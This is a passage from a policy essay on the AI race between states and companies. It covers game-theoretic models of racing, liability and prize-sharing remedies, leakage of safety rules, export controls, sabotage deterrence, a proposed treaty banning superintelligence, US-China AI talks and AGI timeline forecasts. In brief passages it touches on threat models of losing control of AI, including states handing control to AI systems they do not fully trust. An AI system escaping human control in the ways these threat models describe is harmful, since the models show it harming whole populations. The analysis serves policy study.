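- Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
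- Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

If safety research moved at 90% of racing speed, the two limits would fall to 1% and 2%, because a company would give up less growth by waiting for safety. Funding safety research could therefore make AI safer and also make restraint more likely. A ranking based only on direct effects would leave out the second benefit.

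In this model, a greater danger means a more probable disaster, because the companies lose only their profits however many people die. Fudenberg and Koh add that the companies could sustain a safe pace more easily if they also cared about the harm to society.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether it is dangerous for competitors to know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a race helps to keep both of them at a safe pace. If a company can develop an AI model in secret for some time before releasing it, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Unless the risk is very high, the companies can then keep to a safe pace only if the period of secrecy is short.

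Other work also points towards cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", because anyone who believes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to bring war or loss of control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks that build up over time to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

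### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion. Two states are close to having artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each has to decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. Tan gives these payoffs:

deploy first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

let the rival deploy = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

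V is the value of the technology, π is the chance that it is safe, and S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second. D is the harm a disaster does to each state, and I is the cost of deploying. A disaster hits both states whoever causes it, so (1 − π) × D is the same in both lines and cancels when a state compares the two options. The state will therefore deploy first whenever V is above I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π), a threshold that does not contain D.

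Suppose the technology has an 85% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1 and the second state gets nothing. Each state will try to deploy first once the technology is worth more than about 1.2. But deploying has a positive expected value only when the technology is worth more than 4.7 if a disaster would cost each state 20, or more than 18.8 if it would cost 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to lose by it. A larger disaster raises the upper limit of this region but leaves the lower limit at 1.2, so the states do not deploy sooner, but they expect to lose by more of the races they run.

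A larger disaster can make states race harder if each thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks it has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it goes first, and that its rival would have an 85% chance. Going first then brings it an extra benefit of 0.05 × D, where D is the harm a disaster would do. This benefit is 1 if D is 20, and 5 if D is 100. Tan calls this a "saviour premium" and notes that leaders of AI companies have justified their own haste this way.

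Under nuclear deterrence, in Tan's account, a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AI race, waiting offers no such protection if the rival is about to deploy.

D cancels only because Tan assumes that somebody will deploy now and that the chance of failure is the same whoever does. Tan also assumes that AI gets safer the longer researchers work on it, so if one state's waiting delayed deployment, the chance of a disaster would fall and D would no longer cancel.

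*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches an even bleaker result. In its model, each state wants only to be more capable than its rival, and safety falls to the lowest workable level. But a state's payoff contains no term for a disaster, so a larger disaster could not have changed the result.

### What the disagreement turns on

A simplified calculation shows where the models differ. It covers a single decision and ignores everything that happens afterwards. Suppose a state that races wins a prize P unless there is a disaster, and a state that waits gets no prize. The state loses D if there is a disaster. The probability of disaster is p1 if the state races and p2 if it waits.

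- Racing is worth (1 − p1) × P − p1 × D
- Waiting is worth −p2 × D

Racing is therefore better when:

(1 − p1) × P > (p1 − p2) × D

The size of the disaster enters only through p1 − p2, the amount by which the state's own restraint lowers the total risk. If restraint makes no difference, p1 equals p2, D drops out, and the state races however terrible the disaster would be. That is Tan's result. If restraint lowers the risk at all, some disaster is large enough to make waiting the better choice. With a prize of 1 and a 15% risk from racing, the threshold depends on p2:

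| Risk if the state waits | Risk removed by waiting | Waiting is better if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 points | 5.7 |
| 10% | 5 points | 17 |
| 14% | 1 point | 85 |
| 15% | none | no value |
| 20% | waiting adds 5 points | no value |

The last row is Tan's saviour case, in which a more reckless rival takes over and a larger disaster strengthens the argument for racing.

The model by Abraham and colleagues contains both results. If the rival is careful, harm occurs only if the country itself accelerates, so the prospect of severe harm deters it. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the same harm whichever option it chooses, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its choice. In the earlier table, accelerating against an accelerating rival is better by 2 points whether the harm is 1 or 3. Tan replies that their more hopeful finding describes the moment before a race starts,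 whereas Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. On that reading, a government that expects the danger to grow should seek an agreement early, while its restraint can still influence the rival.

These thresholds can be converted into dollars using the earlier figure of $4.7 quadrillion for the death of everyone in the United States. If waiting lowered the risk from 15% to 10%, a US government that used this figure should wait unless it valued the prize at more than about $280 trillion, or nine years of US GDP. If waiting lowered the risk only to 14%, the threshold would fall to about $55 trillion, or less than two years of GDP. The prize includes whatever the government would pay to avoid domination by its rival, and for some governments that amount would be very high.

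Nobody has measured how much one state's restraint would lower the risk. Restraint could help if the rival depends on copying the leader's work or feels less pressure to cut corners, or if the careful state might still finish first. Roussel and colleagues point out that a state might still build its own superintelligence after losing the race. A state that gave up its project would then remove one source of risk, but a rival that saw a chance to take the lead might speed up.

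### How much the winner would take

The case for racing also depends on how much the winner gains. Tan assumes that the second state gets almost nothing, because the first to build AGI would dominate it in every field. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt this. A very advanced system might let its owner dominate a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly less advanced than its own. They compare capability to a ladder and suggest that, to dominate, the winner might have to be on rung 30 while its rival was still on rung 15.

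Such a lead would be hard to gain and keep. A rival could steal the model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reached only the second or third level, well short of what would stop a determined state. They also cite an argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories cannot produce as fast as software improves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

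The best counterargument is that AI may speed up AI research. The United States seems to lead China by about eight or nine months. That lead would matter little if progress were steady, but it could be decisive if the leader's systems made years' worth of progress in that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen and call the question open.

Fear of a disaster can stop a race more easily when the prize is smaller. In the one-shot calculation, halving the prize halves the threshold at which waiting becomes better, from 17 to 8.5. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which two equal states can sustain a pause from 1.6 to 0.8. The cost at which a state would pause even if its rival races falls from 8.9 to 5.9.

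A larger shared danger may not slow a race unless the prize for winning is also smaller. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a game in which a state gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Counting the extra risks of a race lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Their case against racing therefore also depends on a smaller prize and on the claim that a state can influence whether its rival races.

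Governments may respond more to what they believe about the prize than to its true size. A state that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will race as hard as if it were right.

### Two players with accurate beliefs

All of these models simplify who is racing. Most have two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that a government is made up of people with their own contests to win. A US president who faces an election within four years may prefer a quick success to a lower risk of disaster in ten years. Companies have a different reason to accept too much risk, which is that a company can lose no more than it is worth, however many people its product kills.

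Extra players usually make restraint harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% when nobody knows anyone's capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. Tan argues that the cancellation holds for any number of players. The one-shot calculation suggests a milder effect. If four other developers would carry on, one developer's restraint might remove one percentage point of risk instead of five, so the disaster would have to be five times as large to deter that developer from racing.

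Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm it would cause as known. Rendall and colleagues, however, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also warn that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead as well as how dangerous the race is.

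A government that accepted the danger might still give too little weight to its size. In the experiment on programme impact, federal officials valued a benefit 1,000 times as large only about ten times as highly. If a government treated disasters the same way, a disaster 1,000 times as bad as losing the prize would count as only ten times as bad. Ten is below the threshold of 17 in the one-shot calculation, so the government would race, although by its own values it should wait.

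Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater, citing warnings from scientists, opinion polls, a 2023 US executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries set up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and a government can fund a safety institute without slowing down. A newer sign came from the companies in September 2026, when, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the chief executive of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the idea, as did Elon Musk. Critics replied that government action could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

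China's intentions matter as much as American fears. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Tan's assumption that the rival is already racing may not hold, and an American sprint meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

Tan doubts the common expectation that a limited disaster would make governments more cautious. If they learned only how bad the next disaster could be, D would rise, but D cancels out. The disaster would help if it convinced governments that their own restraint lowers the risk, or led them to change the rewards of the race. A government that blamed the disaster on its rival's carelessness might race harder.

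### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change those rewards. One is liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. Before deployment, the developer would put a large sum into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to come before any disaster because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Only the state that deploys first would pay, so the cost would not cancel out between rivals.

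Tan calculates that the liability must equal 2D, twice the cost of a disaster to one state, for a state to deploy only when the two states together expect to gain. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller sum would still discourage some unsafe deployments. The figure does not quite fit the scheme, because Tan's formula assumes the developer pays only if the AI fails, while under the scheme it loses the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If the probability of failure is 15%, a deposit of 0.3 × D would have the same effect. That is still far too much for an extinction, but it could be affordable for a disaster that damaged a power grid or a banking system. The calculation also ignores harm to countries outside the race, which would justify a larger deposit.

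Liability works better for companies than for states. A government can demand a deposit from companies under its laws, but no higher authority can collect one from the United States or China.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the state that came second were sure of half the benefits, neither would gain by deploying first, and both could judge deployment on its own risks. Tan gives a formula for the smallest share that removes the suicide region:

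S = (1 − π) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

With an 85% chance of safety and a deployment cost of 1, the second state needs about 43% of the value if a disaster would cause a loss of 20, and 48% if the loss would be 100. The share approaches half as the disaster grows. The size of the danger therefore affects how much the winner has to share, although it has no effect on whether Tan's states race.

Smaller shares help if restraint also lowers the risk. In the one-shot calculation with risks of 15% and 10%, promising a quarter of the prize to the state that waits lowers the threshold from 17 to about 8, and promising 40% lowers it to 3.

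Tan models such a promise on the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for AI companies to commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. Tan would extend it to states by treaty and combine it with monitoring. Monitoring alone could slow a race in its early years, because a state that knew its rival was far behind could take its time. Near the end, monitoring might speed the race up, because a state that learned its rival was about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system of its own unless it expected a fair share of the gains if it came second.

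Money is easier to share than military power. A winner that could dominate everyone else could break its promise to share, and the losers would have no way to enforce it. Prize-sharing is therefore least credible in a winner-takes-all race, where it would do the most good. It is more credible if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that losers can catch up, since the winner would then still need something from them. Either way, states have the best chance of agreeing on shares before they know which of them will win.

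## Which policies still work when rivals do not follow

A government can pass a safety law without waiting for its rivals, who may then carry on as before, speed up, or copy it. How much of the benefit remains depends on the policy. A vaccine stockpile protects people whatever China does, while a limit on AI training could let China take the lead. A ranking by expected lives saved therefore needs to adjust each policy's estimate separately for how rivals might respond.

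### Leakage

Leakage is the part of a policy's benefit that disappears because the risky activity moves to another country or speeds up there. The term comes from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push steel production into another. The correction is:

net benefit = domestic risk reduction − risk added abroad + risk reduction from rivals copying the policy

Suppose a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. An American safety rule would lower that chance by 0.20 percentage points if nobody reacted to it.

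| Rival's reaction | Domestic reduction | Added abroad | Reduction from copying | Net benefit | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 200,000 |
| Takes over some of the work | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| Rushes to take the lead | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.05 | −50,000 |
| Rushes, but copies part of the rule | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 50,000 |

Without copying, the rule does net harm if it adds more than 0.20 points of risk abroad, which is leakage of more than 100%. Carbon leakage rarely comes near that. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed economic models of carbon leakage in 2014 and found an average of 14%. A steel plant that moves abroad emits roughly as much as it did at home, but an AI developer abroad may be less careful than the one it replaces, and a rival may cut corners if it sees a chance to take the lead. Leakage can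 also be negative. If Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, slower American progress slows them too.

A pause that rivals do not follow mostly postpones the danger, unless researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

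Policies fall into three kinds, depending on where their benefit comes from:

- One-sided policies reduce risk even if no rival state adopts them.
- Reciprocal policies get most of their benefit from rivals doing the same.
- Policies that improve relative position slow a rival down or help one's own side stay ahead. They reduce risk only if the leader uses its advantage well.

### Policies that work alone

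Preparing for pandemics is the clearest example of a policy that works even when rivals do not follow. Vaccines, protective masks and wastewater monitoring lower the death toll from an engineered germ no matter who made it or whose AI helped, and they give no rival a reason to speed up. DNA screening loses a little more of its effect when other countries do not adopt it, because a buyer can order from a foreign company that does not check. If American screening blocked 60% of dangerous orders and a third of the blocked buyers then found a supplier abroad, the screening would still stop 40% of all dangerous orders.

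Governments can also learn more about what AI companies are doing without giving up any lead over rivals. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh recommends a joint committee of Congress that would investigate the companies for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. This 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is not the group's official view, but most of its staff tentatively agree with it. Marsh accepts that better-informed officials might pass bad rules or try to take control of the industry, but thinks this risk is minor.

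Many people would also count protection against theft as a policy that works even if rivals do not follow. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were already trying to steal the best American models on a huge scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

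Marsh is unsure about the strongest form of protection, data centres that could withstand attacks by a rival state. They would make theft much less likely, but they would hide progress from outsiders, so a developer could build far more powerful systems in secret. They might even speed up the race, because a company has more to gain from building models first if it doesn't expect rivals to steal them.

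How much securing model weights helps when rivals do not follow seems to depend on who would steal them. Protection against theft by criminals and terrorists reduces risk whatever China does, but keeping weights from the Chinese government mainly protects the American lead, so the benefit depends on what the United States does with that lead.

### Limits on training and Marsh's four plans

Limits on training are the main policy that depends on rivals adopting it too. Developers make AI more capable partly by training it with more computation, so a legal cap on that computation would slow the development of the most powerful systems. If only one country had a cap, developers elsewhere would soon exceed it, and the same danger would come from a different company. If both leading countries had one, neither would lose ground to the other, but each would want proof that the other was not secretly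 training a larger model.

Marsh describes four ways in which the development of AGI could go:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is keeping to the limits.
- **Plan B:** The US government takes the risk seriously but has no strong agreement with China. It builds a lead of at least a year, then spends that lead on making AI safe. It may sabotage Chinese projects that do not cooperate.
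- **Plan C:** Companies race with little government involvement. The leaders worry somewhat about safety and try to get far enough ahead to work on it later.
- **Plan D:** Companies race, and the leading one is not worried, though a handful of its employees work on the risks.

Marsh thinks that Plan A would carry at most about half the existential risk of Plan B, and that Plans C and D would be riskier than B. Unfortunately, Marsh also thinks that C or D is the most likely to happen and A the least. Marsh based these estimates on judgement rather than calculation.

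The main argument for Plan A over Plan B is that a race between states has no safe way to end. The United States could impose its will on China by force, or hand control to AI systems that it did not fully trust. China might see either coming and escalate, perhaps to war. The two could still make a deal late in the race, but by then each would have spent years building chips that the other had not counted. Plan B would also make it easier for a few leaders to gather power, because they could claim that national security required secrecy.

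If this is right, a policy can be valuable just for making Plan A more likely. Suppose the existential risk is 20% under Plan A and 40% under Plan B. A policy that shifted five percentage points of probability from B to A would lower the total risk by one percentage point (5% × 20 points), even if it did not make any AI system safer.

### A chip registry and inference-only data centres

Marsh proposes two measures of this kind. The simpler one is a chip registry, a database of the location and owner of every powerful AI chip. Without it, either side could sign a deal and hide chips to train on later. Marsh thinks the United States could start alone. Large data centres give off a lot of heat, so intelligence agencies should be able to find most of those abroad, and the Defense Production Act probably lets the government demand the same information from companies at home. The two countries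 could later check their registries against each other.

The other measure is equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh calls such a data centre "inference-only", since "inference" means running a finished model. If unplugging the chips were the only sure way to stop training, AI companies would lose their main source of income under a deal and would lobby hard against it. Marsh wants the government to fund working designs, test them in small data centres, and then require new data centres to be ready to install the equipment quickly. A deal would also need a few thousand trained installers and auditors, which is one reason to start early.

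The registry looks like the better investment if a deal is unlikely. It doesn't slow any American company, and it would help to catch chip smugglers even if China never signed anything. The inference-only equipment would cost more and have few uses without a deal.

Marsh suggests a modest first agreement in which each country reports its AI progress to the other and lets the other verify what happens in its large data centres. The agreement would not limit either side, but inspectors would gain experience and later limits would be easier to check.

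### Why export controls could help or hurt

Export controls on chips slow a rival by limiting its computing power. The time gained lowers the risk only if the leader uses it to make AI safer rather than to build faster.

Marsh neither recommends nor opposes export controls, and says that opinions within the AI Futures Project vary. One argument for the controls is that a country further ahead has more room to be cautious. Another is that China has more reason to make a deal if it expects to lose the race, although the United States has less reason to make one if it expects to win.

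The same export controls could have opposite effects. Suppose a deal is worth 6 points to each country, and each accepts it only if racing is worth less. The controls lower the value of racing by 2 points for China and raise it by 2 points for the United States.

| Situation | Racing is worth to the US | Racing is worth to China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China reluctant, no controls | 3 | 7 | China refuses |
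| China reluctant, with controls | 5 | 5 | Both accept |
| China willing, no controls | 5 | 3 | Both accept |
| China willing, with controls | 7 | 1 | The US refuses |

Remarks by American officials fit both halves of the table. Lawder reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thought Beijing was interested in discussing AI safeguards because the United States was ahead, and doubted that there would be talks if China led. That supports using controls to get China to negotiate. In September, however, President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which looks more like the last row of the table. Neither remark is good evidence of what China wants.

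Controls also encourage smuggling, which makes a registry less complete, and encourage China to make its own chips. Both effects could undermine a later deal. In November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own, AsiaOne reported. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, controls could still work well for the next few years. Marsh considers them most useful if powerful AI arrives soon.

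Marsh is more hopeful about controls on chipmaking machines, since these delay a Chinese chip industry instead of encouraging it, though they could also push China to develop its own machines. The United States could combine these controls with looser rules for chips that report their location or have other built-in means of verification, which would give China computing power that both sides could track.

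### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, relies on threats instead of trust. It predicts that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and bombing its data centres if those failed. A state that expected this would not try for dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

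Threatening to attack rivals' AI projects requires no agreement between states. The main objection is that states would have to know how close their rivals were to a decisive advance and what would provoke an attack. Unlike a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else, a training run that will produce such an advance may look like any other, so a state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Bombing a data centre also leaves the researchers' ideas intact.

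Marsh thinks sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war. Even preparing for sabotage might prompt China to protect its data centres better or to strike first.

A ranking by expected loss has to include the risk that threatening sabotage leads to war. If the threat lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. If it also raised the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people by five points, it would cause 50 million deaths in expectation. The threat would do net harm if it raised the chance of such a war by more than eight points.

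### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as likely to cause extinction, want a ban. Their treaty would start with the United States and China and extend to every country that might build superintelligence. It would measure a training run by its number of arithmetical operations, or FLOP:

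- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

The limit would rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could still use existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips, and inspectors would have continuing access to known ones until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring were ready.

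The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. If each year's improvements cut the computation needed for a given result to a third, a model trained at the limit three years from now would match one trained today with 27 times the computation. Research is harder to police than hardware because a new algorithm needs no factory and may fit on a page.

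Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They would accept these drawbacks to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction. They point out that societies already take strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters, such as nuclear accidents.

The main objection to the treaty is that no government is close to agreeing, and its proponents acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Its rank depends on how much it would reduce the risk and how much diplomacy would raise its chance of adoption. If the treaty would halve a 10% risk of extinction, and a year of diplomacy would raise its chance of adoption by one in 1,000, that year of diplomacy would lower the risk by 0.005 percentage points. That would save 400,000 lives in expectation,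 twenty times as many as Policy B in the earlier example. But the one in 1,000 is a guess, and if the true figure were one in 100,000, Policy B would save five times as many lives as the diplomacy.

### How much lead safety rules cost

A long pause by the United States alone could use up its whole lead. Most proposed rules ask for much less.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). If the tests stopped all of a company's work for 30 days, the company would lose about an eighth of an eight-month lead. But it can train its next model while officials test the last one, so it mainly loses a month of sales. The delays also do not add up across releases,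 so a company that releases every model 30 days late stays 30 days behind where it would have been.

Rules also cost money. The essayist Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) that the rules then under discussion would add something like 1% to the cost of training a model. This can be converted roughly into time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth:

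| Computation lost to the rule | Time lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | under 3 days |
| 10% | about 4 weeks |
| 50% | 6 months |

These figures leave out the time of researchers and lawyers, which may be scarcer than chips. They would also be far too low for a rule that limited how companies use AI to speed up their own research, because a company under that rule could fall behind quickly even if the rule cost it no money.

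Some safety rules would protect the lead. Suppose a stolen model would wipe out an eight-month lead, and better security cut the chance of a theft from 30% to 20%. That would save 24 days of lead on average, several times the delay from a rule that slows development by 1%. Lighter rules on testing, reporting and security therefore give rivals little chance to gain ground, and leakage is probably small.

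### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and American officials feared attacks on the financial system. According to Lawder, the two countries planned a protocol of best practices to keep terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Rivals can agree on this easily because neither government wants such groups to have the models and neither has to slow its own work.

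By September the US and China had a regular forum. China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents then met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but late that night the White House published plans for further talks and for the channel on AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

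The two governments' announcements are nearly identical but name the technology differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese State Council called it "AI", as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. More importantly, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

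The next round of the dialogue was due by November, when the presidents met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's account of that summit, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), mentions no result from the dialogue and describes continuing disputes over AI chips and export controls.

The summit's main result on AI was the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent first said that it covered any military decision made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A small drone strike might fall under the first description but not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

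None of this requires either country to adopt a safety rule, so it adds almost nothing to the copying term in the leakage formula. It may still lower the risk of war, since a government that can call its rival about a runaway AI system is less likely to mistake the system's actions for an attack.

### Whether similar rules amount to reciprocity

Several countries have written similar rules for frontier AI without negotiating them. The essay published by GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, gives these examples:

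- **Which models count:** South Korea's AI law uses about 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, along with a model's capability and its effects on society. A Chinese standards framework has a special tier near the same size, and a draft bill in the US Congress aims for a comparable threshold.
- **Tests before release:** The US has its voluntary scheme, and the Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks. The European Union places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models.
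- **Incident reports:** California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, New York gives them about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting.

The essay argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures like these, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety, and build larger agreements on them later.

The rules are similar, but they are not reciprocal. Under a reciprocal policy, each country keeps its rule because the other does, and can find out if the other stops. If China dropped its testing standards, no American rule would change, and Washington might not notice. The rules also differ in force, since some are laws while others are voluntary schemes, drafts or one laboratory's own policy. They involve tests and reports rather than restraint, and their threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would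 ban training.

Similar rules can still reduce leakage. A developer has less reason to move if it would face the same tests elsewhere, and if testing delays American and Chinese companies by a month each, the gap between them stays the same. For the ranking, though, a policy should get credit only for the copying it causes. In the leakage table, copying turned a loss of 50,000 lives into a gain of 50,000. If the rival had planned to adopt the same rule anyway, the rival's 0.10 points would not count, and the American rule would still do net harm.

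The incident reports could become reciprocal with little extra work. The essay suggests a common list of critical incidents, including stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and serious loss of control, with about 72 hours to report them. If the United States and China used that list for their new channel, each would know when to contact the other. Each could also compare the other's reports with its own intelligence, which would be an easy first test of whether the other keeps its word.

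## Choosing policies when nobody knows how soon the danger will come

A government needs a timeline, meaning an estimate of when AI systems with a stated dangerous capability will exist, to judge whether a policy will take effect in time. Forecasts available in late 2026 range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond, so the ranking can't assume a particular date.

### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events:

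- **AGI, with no definition:** 2027. This is the last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich.
- **AI that outperforms top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost:** 2050. This is the median of a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares it with Benaich's prediction.
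- **AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress:** 2038. This is the median in Ord's *Broad Timelines*, written in March 2026. His 80% range runs from three years to 100.
- **A "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI:** probably 2027, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.
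- **AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks:** a 35–65% chance before 2028, also from Lifland and colleagues.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Their forecast dates therefore show how little time there might be, and a government that expects a slowdown should use later dates.

The forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's most bullish forecaster still gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

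Most of the November change came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

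Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have read too much into METR's study of progress towards automating AI research. The findings do not show that an automated researcher would soon master everything else, which may need data from outside the laboratory. METR also did not rule out that Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power for experiments. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep the latest AI imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

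Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's forecast of 2050. It is weaker evidence about when AI will surpass people at nearly everything, because no forecaster has a record on that question.

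The most useful date for ranking policies is the "decisive date", the last one on which a policy can still lower the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls a similar date the "point of no return" and distinguishes it from the dates when AI gains a capability and when people feel the effects. That point could come before any visible disaster. Each danger has its own decisive date, so a policy against engineered germs may have more or less time than one against loss of control.

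### How preparation time changes a policy's value

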